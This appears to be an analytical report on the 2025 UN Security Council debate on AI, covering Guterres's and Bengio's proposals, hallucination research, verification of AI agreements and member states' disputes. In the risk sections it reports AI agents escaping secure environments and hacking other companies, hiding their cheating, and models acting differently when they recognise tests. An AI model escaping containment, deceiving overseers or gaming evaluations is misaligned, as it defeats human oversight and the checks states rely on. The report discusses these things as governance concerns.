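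Guterres put human control over the use of force first. "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm," he said. He repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, a deadline that governments will miss. He also said that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans and not machines must make any decision to use them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that Bengio supports, notes that the American and Chinese presidents accepted the same principle in 2024. But Guterres's wording is narrower than that of the Blueprint from the Seoul summit, which also covers systems that inform a nuclear decision. His wording would still allow a president to make that decision with only six minutes to act on a computer's warning.

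His second priority was regulation that covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. For military systems he wanted legal reviews, human accountability and safeguards against misuse, and he said AI must never make prohibited weapons easier to get. He urged states to begin a dedicated process on military AI, open to all of them, as he had recommended in a report to the General Assembly.

Guterres's next priority was what the UN calls information integrity. He was concerned about deepfakes (fabricated audio or video) aimed at peace talks, humanitarian access and elections. He wanted governments, online platforms, the media and civil society to work together to detect them and quickly trace the source of information. Of the four priorities, this is probably the closest to the Council's daily work, which includes overseeing peacekeeping missions and following ceasefires. Neither his speech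 nor South Korea's concept note gave an example of a fabricated recording that had damaged a peace process.

Finally, he asked governments to close the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries by paying for training, computing power, public infrastructure and more diverse data. His report, published the month before, covered voluntary options for financing this.

The only task Guterres gave the Council by name was to join member states in ensuring that military AI complies with international law and stays under human control. Otherwise he directed governments to the General Assembly and to the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue it had recently created. He did not mention the new UN body for AI that he had supported in 2023.

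### Bengio's forecast

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, spoke by video link. He said AI systems' ability to solve problems and act on their own had improved faster than he and other experts had expected. Companies were also beginning to use AI for AI research, which might speed up progress further. He said he could not predict the future, but if the trend continued, some systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks "in as little as five years, maybe 10 years".

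Much of what Bengio told the Council came from the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. World leaders commissioned the series at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. More than a hundred experts contribute, and over thirty countries and international organisations nominate advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the remedies Bengio proposed were his own.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, appeared five months after the debate. By then, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Performance was uneven, and the same systems could fail to count the objects in a picture. According to the report, progress between now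 and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. This fits Bengio's forecast but isn't an independent test of it, because he also led the report.

The report used evidence from before December 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since. Bengio's five-year estimate now looks cautious for work whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, but it is harder to say for tasks that call for judgement.

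### The study on hallucinations

Bengio's main argument was that scientists do not know how to design AI that will reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. As evidence, he cited a new OpenAI study of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. He said the study had found them to be "unavoidable with currently known designs", although the study did not find this.

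Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, separate two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. The researchers compared writing a true statement with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. They then proved a lower limit on a pretrained model's errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the "is it valid?" task) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

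The division's result is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. So a model that can't tell a true birthday from a false one will invent birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of all those birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

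Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only for "base" models, which have had only pretraining. A system can always decline to answer. They give the example of a program that answers what it can with a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

According to the study, finished products still make things up because most of the tests that developers use in the second stage of training give no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. The older model answered nearly all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks first if only correct answers count. The summary, published nearly three weeks before the debate, also lists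 the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, adds an experiment with models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The researchers had each model answer 4,326 questions twice and decline whenever its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use the method. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

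Bengio attributed to OpenAI a conclusion it had publicly rejected, though he was not the only one to read the study that way. In its headline for *OpenAI Paper*, heise online called hallucinations "apparently unavoidable". Some researchers believe this on other grounds. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, maintains that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee a minimum rate of hallucination.

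The mistake doesn't undermine his broader argument, because getting a birthday wrong is a different failing from disobeying an instruction. The real finding might even have supported his argument better, since developers rewarded their models for correct answers and the models learned to bluff, a small example of training producing behaviour nobody asked for.

### Three risks

Bengio described three risks. He feared that very capable AI would give a few companies, countries or individuals a decisive economic, political or military advantage. He also expected criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to use it for cyberattacks, disinformation and the development of chemical and biological weapons. The third risk was misalignment, where a system does not act as people intend. He said that AI could, at worst, "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should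 plan for this even if the probability was small. Later in the meeting, the American representative dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress.

The evidence is strongest for malicious use. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and government-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, and that an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It is uncertain how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling the materials would still hinder such a person.

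The 2026 edition has no separate section on the concentration of power. Its editors narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Bengio was right.

The report, published in February 2026, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them. However, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that by August, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. The report's definition of loss of control is stricter, requiring that nobody have a clear way to regain control. But the agents had done something their developers had tried to prevent, which is the kind of failure Bengio had described to the Council.

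He has repeated the warning since these incidents. In July 2026, as co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, he said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause a catastrophe (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In September he returned to the Council and told members that uncontrolled agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating on assigned tasks (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

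### Safe design and red lines

Bengio wanted far more research on AI that is safe by design. He had recently founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". This would be a trustworthy system that could also serve as a guardrail by checking whether other AI systems meet safety requirements and follow instructions. He said the world needed many more such projects.

He also asked governments to agree on red lines. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines two days before the debate. The list has since passed 300 names and includes Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Yi Zeng, who briefed the Council in 2023. The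 signatories want an international agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026.

The campaign defines a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its organisers give examples but don't endorse a particular list. Some examples would ban uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and two of these match Guterres's demands on nuclear and autonomous weapons. Others would ban building certain systems, such as AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without permission, or that people can't shut down after losing control of it.

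Some of these lines are much easier to draw than others. Whether a machine can launch a missile without a person's approval is a yes-or-no question. Another example would ban using AI that is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations, and governments could argue for years about how to measure persuasiveness. The organisers leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

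The campaign answers doubts that rivals would sign by pointing out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both date from the Cold War. The Biological Weapons Convention is a mixed precedent, though, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

### Checking that countries keep an agreement

This is why Bengio told the Council that countries that may not trust each other need agreements they can verify. Suppose two rival powers promise not to build a certain kind of AI. Each could gain by building it in secret while the other holds back, and both know this. Without a way to check, a cautious government will assume its rival is cheating and keep building. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, compares such agreements with those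 on arms control and climate, where verification has also been central.

Bengio referred the members to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a six-page brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General. According to the brief, the techniques for examining the inner workings of an advanced model are not yet good enough to prove to an outsider what it will do. Inspectors would therefore have to check things around the model: how much computing power a developer uses, where that computing power is located, what data went into training, and whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised.

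Computing power is the most promising of these. Advanced AI needs a lot of it, and the amount used in training had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large data centres are hard to hide. Chips, unlike data and algorithms, can't be copied and sent abroad in seconds, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The brief describes several ways to use this, along with human audits, whistleblower protection and software logs that are hard to falsify.

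| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Developers report a large training run beforehand, and companies that supply computing power check the report before granting access | At first it would cover only large training runs |
| Confidential computing | Developer and inspector agree on a test program, which runs on a secure chip and reveals only the result | It may not withstand a state's attempts to break in |
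| Tamper-detecting meters | Devices fitted to existing data centres record power use and traffic between chips | They can't show what the chips are computing |
| New chips | Hardware confirms, or even enforces, limits on a computation | Experts disagree about whether it is possible |
| Neutral data centres | Rival countries build and guard a site together for sensitive work | The rivals have to agree to build it |

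Optimists think building checks into hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think it can't be done. Smuggled chips and data centres rented in other countries could defeat some of the methods, and governments may refuse inspections that would expose military secrets. The Board suggests beginning with self-reporting and software logs while the hardware is being developed.

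Two findings in the 2026 safety report make the task look harder than it did when Bengio spoke. The first is that a growing share of AI's improvement comes from work done after the initial training and from giving a model more computing power while it answers, so a system of advance notice for big training runs could miss much of it. The second is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make proof that a developer ran the agreed tests less useful.

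### Choi's case for smaller and more widely shared AI

Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University who grew up in South Korea, spoke about "scaling", the practice of improving AI by using ever more data and computing power. She said it had produced impressive results but had left the most advanced models in the hands of a few companies in a few countries. This excluded most of the world's researchers, she argued, and narrowed the science, because finding a better method takes experiments they can't afford. She said little about the dangers that the other two speakers focused on, and did not mention weapons or war.

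She wanted scientists to design smaller systems from the outset. Children acquire common sense by observing the world rather than by reading endless text, and she asked whether AI could learn similarly, from far less data. She also wanted such a system to recognise what it does not know. OpenAI's work on hallucinations partly supports this idea. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

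Choi also called for AI that serves more languages and cultures, saying, "Global access must be the North Star." She said leading models did worse in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions. She thought developers couldn't fix this afterwards and would have to rethink their training data, objectives and tests.

She asked governments and international bodies to fund risky research that companies avoid because it may not bring a quick profit. She also asked them to build public infrastructure, including open data in many languages, tests of how well AI handles different cultures, and shared computing power for universities and countries that have none. Her third request was for them to fund fellowships, training and joint institutes. Fei-Fei Li, also of Stanford, had asked the Council for similar public investment nine months earlier.

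The evidence supports Choi's description of the problem. Bengio and colleagues found that AI still performs worse in languages that are rare in its training data, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10% does. Scientists don't yet know whether small models can catch up with the largest ones, and Choi presented this as an open question.

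Her remedy also conflicts with Bengio's, although neither mentioned it. Both disliked the concentration of AI in a few hands, which cheaper models would help reduce. But verification through computing power works only while advanced AI needs enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers. If Choi's researchers learned to build equally capable systems with modest equipment, inspectors would have much less to count, and dangerous uses would be harder to trace. Bengio and colleagues already see this problem with downloadable models that people run privately. These models are valuable to people with few resources, but nobody can recall them after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

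Guterres's position has a similar gap. He asked for human control over every use of force, which assumes that the person in charge can predict what the system will do. If Bengio is right that developers can't guarantee this, requiring an officer to approve each strike will not be enough, because the machine may do something other than what the officer approved. The treaty Guterres wanted would need some of the technical research Bengio asked for.

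## How Council members disagreed about the Council's role

Ten of the fifteen members said in the debate that the Security Council had some role in AI: China, Denmark, France, Greece, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia and South Korea. A resolution needs only nine votes, but these members' ideas of that role ranged from giving peacekeepers better tools to governing AI outright, and Russia or the United States could veto any resolution they agreed on.

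Members disagreed about whether AI as such falls within the Council's mandate, who should make rules for it, and who benefits from the word "responsible". The table, based on the United Nations transcript of the first day, shows each speaker's position on the Council's role and on where any rules should come from.

| Member | Part for the Council | Where rules should come from |
|---|---|---|
| China | "Indispensable", mainly in peacekeeping and against terrorists' use of AI | The UN, by broad consensus |
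| France | A specific one, within its existing work | International law and talks already under way |
| Russia | None for AI in general | UN bodies open to every state |
| United Kingdom | Spoke of the UN as a whole | International law, with new safeguards |
| United States | Named none | National law, and deals between governments |
| Algeria | Named none | The new Global Dialogue on AI governance |
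| Denmark | Welcomed its involvement | A global framework under international law |
| Greece | To "govern the age of AI" | New international mechanisms |
| Guyana | To ensure responsible use and enforce its own resolutions | Inclusive international standards |
| Pakistan | Named none | The UN system, with human control required |
| Panama | To promote international standards | A new international regulatory framework |
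| Sierra Leone | To encourage good practice and safeguards | A framework led by the UN |
| Slovenia | To act on AI's effects on peace | International law, which the Council could reaffirm |
| Somalia | To champion guidelines for peacekeeping and security | All states and regional organisations |
| South Korea | To seek "new collective responses" | Common global norms |

### Whether AI is the Council's business

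Russia was the only member to argue outright that AI in general is not a matter for the Council. Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, said he found it difficult to see how such a "generic topic" fitted the Council's mandate to maintain international peace and security. He had expressed the same doubt at the British briefing two years before.

This objection is stronger than it may sound. Armies also depend on electricity, shipping and weather forecasts, and nobody asks the Council to oversee those. If a possible military use were enough to justify oversight, the Council, where five members hold vetoes and decisions can bind every state, could claim authority over much of the world's economy.

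The debate gave some support to this worry. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, warned that AI could add as much to the world's electricity consumption as Japan uses. Polyanskiy himself discussed AI's effects on jobs and economic growth. *AI on the Agenda*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, noted that speakers had raised many different threats, some involving other technologies, and concluded that the Council would need to narrow its focus if it did more work on AI.

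But Polyanskiy also weakened his own case. He warned that a race between rivals to develop a technology that is "not yet fully known or controllable" could pose an existential risk to humanity, as the arms race does, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. The Council already has a role in arms races because Article 26 of the Charter makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, though it has done little with that power.

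Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Hilton Todd, answered Russia most directly. He said parties to conflicts were already using AI to evade sanctions and other obligations the Council had imposed, and that this made ceasefires harder to reach. If he is right, the Council needs no new mandate, because it would only be enforcing its own decisions. But Todd gave no examples, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is.

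Peacekeeping provides better evidence. Security Council Report describes a disinformation campaign in Lebanon in December 2022 that preceded an attack in which one UN peacekeeper died and three were injured. In surveys two years later, 44% of personnel in the four largest missions reported that such harmful content was growing. Security Council Report does not attribute the attack in Lebanon to AI, but AI makes false stories much cheaper to produce. Peacekeeping missions are also starting to use AI. The one in the Central African Republic is developing an AI agent to help with analysis, and the one in Cyprus is building a tool to search its historical data. The Council writes these missions' mandates, so it will have to deal with AI to some extent whether or not it debates the subject.

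Governments outside the Council also discussed its role when the debate resumed on 25 September, according to the UN transcript. Burundi's foreign minister said the Council had "full legitimacy" to address AI. Estonia, which suffered one of the first large state-backed cyberattacks almost twenty years ago, wanted the Council to recognise AI as integral to its core mandate. Germany's speaker described Russia's attack on Kyiv with about 600 drones that August and said AI needed to be on the Council's agenda, though he did not say that AI had guided the drones.

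Estonia's claim is harder to defend than Guyana's. Guyana only needed to show that AI was interfering with something the Council already does, while Estonia was asking the Council to treat a whole technology as a security matter. Russia objected to this, and Brazil had warned against it in 2023. Most Council members stayed closer to Guyana's position. France, for example, limited the Council's role to conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. Russia's objection is weak when applied to this narrower role. Security Council Report's 2026 study concluded that the main remaining question was how the Council could address these technologies more consistently.

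### Pakistan's account of its conflict with India

Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, gave an example of the kind of case the Council exists to deal with. He said that in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions and high-speed cruise missiles against another for the first time. Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area until they find a target. He called the missiles "dual capable", meaning they can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. He did not name the state that had used the weapons, but he plainly meant India.

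Asif concluded that AI makes it politically and practically easier to start using force, leaves leaders less time for diplomacy, and mixes cyber, physical and information operations in unpredictable ways.

The loss of time is the most alarming of these when both sides have nuclear weapons, because a government that detects an incoming missile may have only minutes to judge whether the warhead is nuclear. But that danger would exist without AI, since it comes from the missile's speed and uncertainty about what it carries. The loitering munitions are a better example, although Asif did not say how much they had done without a human operator, and his account is one side's version of a recent war.

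India answered the next day through Sibi George, a senior official in its foreign ministry, who neither confirmed nor denied what Asif had said about the weapons. In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, George (2025) said that a country in India's neighbourhood had for decades sponsored cross-border terrorism "under the nuclear overhang", meaning that its nuclear weapons protected it from retaliation. He said that its delegation's interest in the future of warfare was understandable, but that responsible conduct applied to all of a state's policies.

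George also said that states should discuss arms control in inclusive and transparent forums, such as the General Assembly and the UN Disarmament Commission, in which all UN members can take part. India had an obvious reason to prefer these forums, since Pakistan had a seat on the Council and India did not. But the exchange also suggests that a debate about AI in real wars, though more useful than one about AI in the abstract, is more likely to turn into an argument about who is to blame for the war.

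### How the American and Russian objections differ

*UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, presents the disagreement as being over whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks. That describes the American objection well, but Russia's objection was different.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. According to the United Nations summary, he said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He wanted to rely instead on free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations.

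This argument is partly about economic growth, but its stronger part is about power. An international regulator able to stop dangerous AI would need authority over the companies that build it and detailed knowledge of their systems. Governments that censor and spy on their own citizens would have a say in how the regulator used that authority and knowledge. Someone worried about this could reasonably prefer many national regulators, even if that meant weaker safeguards. *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, said more bluntly that the UN was not going to dictate American policy on AI.

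Kratsios said the United States would help its allies and trading partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems", and that an export programme would supply "full-stack" packages of American technology, from the hardware to the finished applications. He said the standard for military and intelligence uses would be the protections in American law. He did not mention international law, which nearly every other member brought up in some form.

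Several speakers disagreed with Kratsios's rejection of central control. Panama said the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone wanted a global one to restrain the few countries and companies that dominate AI. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said the Council must rise to govern the age of AI as it had once risen to the challenges of nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. Guterres was not proposing central control, at least that afternoon, because the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue he promoted can't bind governments. Kratsios's objection makes little sense as an argument against the Council in particular, since the United States can veto any resolution there that would bind it.

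Kratsios's speech departed sharply from the US position in December 2024, when Blinken wanted the Council to help enforce international norms. The Stimson Center noted the change in tone. Kratsios did not, however, say that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI. He rejected global AI governance again in New Delhi five months after the debate, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

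Polyanskiy, speaking for Russia, wanted universal agreements in which states took the leading role. He thought the UN should coordinate the world's work on AI, and he asked members not to assume that his view of the Council applied to the UN as a whole. He complained that the Council has only fifteen members and a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation" of Western states, and that these states might use it to protect their lead in technology.

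The numbers partly support his claim. Six of the Council's fifteen members in 2025 belonged to NATO (Denmark, France, Greece, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States), although only about a sixth of UN members do. The United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea, an American ally, had called the Council's three formal meetings on AI. But six votes are not enough to pass a resolution, and Russia could veto one anyway. The Western members have a real advantage in setting the agenda and shaping how others discuss it, but they can't use the Council to impose rules on Russia.

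Because the two objections differ, a compromise that satisfies one country may not satisfy the other. A treaty that all states helped negotiate in the General Assembly might satisfy Russia, at least in principle, but the United States would probably still see it as an attempt at central control. Regular Council meetings that produced no rules would give the United States little to reject, but they would still take place in the forum Russia objects to.

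### The Council and the General Assembly

The UN Charter gives both the Security Council and the General Assembly a claim to the subject. It makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments and allows the Assembly to consider the general principles of disarmament and recommend them to states. It doesn't define the boundary between these roles.

Polyanskiy proposed dividing the work among existing forums. The Global Mechanism, a new permanent body for talks on cybersecurity, would handle cyberattacks that involve AI, and the Disarmament Commission and the Geneva group on lethal autonomous weapons would handle military AI. He called it premature, as Nebenzia had in 2024, to move the discussion elsewhere while the forums for military AI had yet to agree on basic terms.

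Most of these forums are open to everyone, which is an advantage over the Council. They also work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Russia therefore gives up no blocking power by preferring them to the Council, where it has a veto.

The charge that the Council is duplicating work done elsewhere is strongest for cybersecurity, where the General Assembly's long-running talks have already produced agreed norms of responsible behaviour. Security Council Report found no comparable process covering the other new technologies, and said this leaves Council members without a single body of analysis to consult. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue will not fill the whole gap, because the Assembly limited both to civilian AI. Several members, including China and France, welcomed them in speeches that were largely about security.

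Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the clearest account of how the Council and the Assembly could share the work. He wanted them to act as partners and build on the Assembly's existing discussions of military AI. He said the Council could use AI in its own operations and give governments a place to exchange experience. It should also be ready for an incident in which AI leads one state to misread another's intentions, and he did not rule out a role for it in coordinating the response. This last suggestion is the most persuasive, because a crisis between two states may unfold within hours and negotiating rules among 193 states takes years. Uzbekistan and Switzerland made similar arguments, and Switzerland added that the Council should build on other efforts without duplicating them.

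Among the permanent members, France came closest to this view. Its representative said the Council had a specific role, so long as it added value on issues within its mandate and stayed consistent with talks elsewhere. France wanted the Geneva group to keep working towards rules for autonomous weapons, beyond 2026 if necessary. It also feared that separate sets of rules would turn into competing national models.

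Lammy was less specific about the Council's role. He reminded members that Britain had been the first to bring AI to the Council, called the pace of change "a lightning strike", and said superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, was on the horizon. But he put his hopes mainly in what he called resilience, by which he meant learning to use the tools and building them safely into society. He praised Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report, both of which are outside the UN.

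China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable", the strongest word any permanent member used, but he gave the Council modest tasks. He said it should explore how AI could help peacekeeping and give due attention to misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. He wanted people to stay in control of military AI and governments to prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. He also asked all countries, especially major ones, to act prudently and avoid an arms race.

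But he gave the Council no role in holding the great powers' armies to any of this. China wanted the Council to watch armed groups and support its own missions. China has had reservations even on peacekeeping. According to Security Council Report, it said in a 2021 debate that missions should consult the host country before using technology for surveillance.

The smaller European members put more emphasis on international law. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said AI's effect on peace "by its very nature" required the Council to act. Her country was willing to consider having the Council recognise that humanitarian and human rights law must guide decisions about AI. In 2024, one member had insisted on removing references to those two bodies of law from the Swiss statement. Denmark's representative said that international law covered weapons that use AI and that nobody could delegate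 responsibility to a machine.

Mitsotakis argued for the largest Council role, but his comparison with nuclear weapons shows why that role would be difficult. Governments negotiated the main nuclear treaties outside the Council, and the permanent members kept their own arsenals. The Council would face a similar problem with military AI, because states with vetoes are among the technology's leading developers and users.

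Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told the resumed session that Russia was using AI to kill and destroy in Ukraine, and might share what it had learned with North Korea or Iran. Russia would veto any Council action on this. The General Assembly could pass a resolution about it, but could not make Russia comply.

### Who gains from "responsible" AI

Lee had asked countries to unite around the responsible use of AI. Polyanskiy asked who would decide what counted as responsible. He said rules of this kind divide AI into good and bad uses, and he expected the same small group of countries to decide which were which.

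The serious worry behind this is that a country that leads in AI can write a standard its own systems already meet, then call its rivals' systems irresponsible and refuse to sell them the chips they need to catch up. Ma objected to this kind of refusal when he criticised countries for putting "high fences around a small yard". American officials had used that phrase to describe strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies, and Ma turned it against them. He also accused unnamed governments of stretching national security too far. Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, made the same complaint the next day, using Lee's image of a "silicon curtain". Lee had warned that the curtain might fall if countries failed to prepare, but Ryzhenkov said the West was drawing it on purpose.

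Russia's example did not support its complaint well. Polyanskiy cited the "Seoul AI Summit of 2024" as a closed summit on military AI, and said the organisers had not invited most developing countries. But 96 countries attended Seoul's summit on military AI, and his description better fits the smaller meeting on AI safety four months earlier. His complaint also doesn't apply to the resolution on military AI that South Korea and the Netherlands took to the General Assembly, where every state could vote.

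Polyanskiy presented himself as defending the global South, and the African members shared his concern about who controls the technology. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that internet coverage was 38% in Africa, compared with a world average above 68%. He said the continent had 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations. He added that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones.

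Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders hold the data and the technology that a society depends on. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said the subject of AI was "quite visceral" for Africans because of their history with earlier technologies. Ships had carried them into slavery, he said, and gunpowder had decimated them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

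None of the three reached Russia's conclusion. Somalia wanted the Council to champion guidelines and monitor new threats. Sierra Leone said the Council had a "critical role" and that its work complemented the Assembly's. Algeria named no task for the Council, but Attaf welcomed the debate and did not question the Council's right to hold it. The three may have wanted a say wherever the discussion took place. Africa has no permanent seat on the Council, so each African member is elected and has two years to use its place there.

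Their complaint also applies to the American offer. Kratsios presented exports as a way for other countries to become sovereign in AI, but a government that buys its hardware, models and applications from one foreign supplier may find it hard to switch later. Kenya's technology minister, William Kabogo, said that developing countries must be "co-authors, not mere rule takers" of the emerging order. China's offer of 200 training and assistance programmes for developing countries raises a milder version of the same problem if recipients come to rely on Chinese systems.

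Almost any policy can be called "responsible". Kratsios wanted the "responsible diffusion" of AI, by which he meant American exports with little regulation. Mitsotakis said democracies must "responsibly invest" in AI for defence because hostile powers were racing ahead. Ma said China had taken a responsible approach to military AI, though China had declined in Seoul to endorse the Blueprint on that subject. George used the word to criticise Pakistan.

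Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Enrique Ochoa, said that speaking of responsible use was not enough. He argued that nobody can call a military system responsible until it is clear how predictably it will behave. Bengio had raised much the same concern with the members on the first day.

Some members tried to define "responsible" use more precisely. Panama rejected autonomous systems that make lethal decisions without effective human intervention. Pakistan wanted a ban on applications that lack meaningful human control, and Algeria said a human must always make the decision to use lethal force. Denmark and Slovenia tied responsible use to humanitarian and human rights law.

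Defining responsible use as obeying existing law is also the best reply to Polyanskiy's question, because nobody needs a new authority to decide what counts as responsible. The Geneva Conventions bind Russia like every other state, and no group of Western states wrote them for its own benefit. The definition still leaves out a lot, because the law of war barely covers who may buy advanced chips or what duties private developers have to the public.

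Members also disagreed about oversight of the private companies that build most advanced AI. Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, said the companies' work "cannot continue to escape public scrutiny" and wanted independent audits of AI systems. Kratsios said American companies were already making AI more reliable under the highest standards of the commercial sector.

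## The measures that governments proposed

The debate opened on the afternoon of 24 September, resumed for just over three hours on the afternoon of the 25th, and ended with a fifty-minute session on the morning of the 26th. The file title on the United Nations page dates the last session to the 25th, but the chair had suspended the meeting that day until ten o'clock the next morning, and Türkiye's deputy foreign minister began the last session by remarking that the debate was on its third day.

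Between 76 and 79 governments probably spoke in the debate. *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a total of 83 participants, including international organisations. Forty governments spoke on the second day, counting Kenya, which the United Nations list of speakers omits, and ten more spoke on the third. The president of the European Council, the Holy See, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and INTERPOL also spoke in these resumed sessions, which leaves 29 participants for the first day. How many of those 29 were governments depends on whether the ministry counted Guterres and the two scientists.

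Most speakers discussed only principles, such as human control and respect for international law. A minority proposed measures that the Council or another body could take. Some governments wanted the Council to be better informed about AI, some wanted it to use AI in its own work, and others wanted new rules.

### Keeping the Council informed

Slovenia made the simplest proposal of the debate when it asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General. Somalia's was nearly as simple: it wanted the Council to monitor new threats. Such briefings would need evidence, and according to the United Nations transcript, Sierra Leone's foreign minister said there was little hard data on how widely AI is used in conflicts or what effect it has. He called for a comprehensive global mapping and risk assessment.

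In the resumed sessions, Malaysia cited reports by UN experts that Israel was using AI to kill on a larger scale in Gaza. Israel's representative did not discuss the reports and complained that some delegations had politicised the debate. Council members had no shared account of the facts, which would have helped them assess both speeches.

But armies keep their software secret, and software is hard to count. Since 1991 the General Assembly has asked governments to report their international transfers of tanks, aircraft and other major weapons each year to a public register. Reporting is voluntary, and the register works as well as it does because weapons like tanks are visible. A new targeting program could be installed as an update to a drone already on the register.

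Burundi wanted an international expert mechanism on AI's risks to peace and security, involving UN agencies, research centres and governments. This would fill a gap because the new Scientific Panel covers only civilian AI. Mexico asked the Council to encourage technical and legal discussions of specific risks, including biases that harm countries with less technology of their own. In March 2026, Security Council Report recommended something similar, an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security. It also recommended that UN staff keep a running record of the wording the Council had already agreed on technology, so that diplomats wouldn't have to start each negotiation from nothing.

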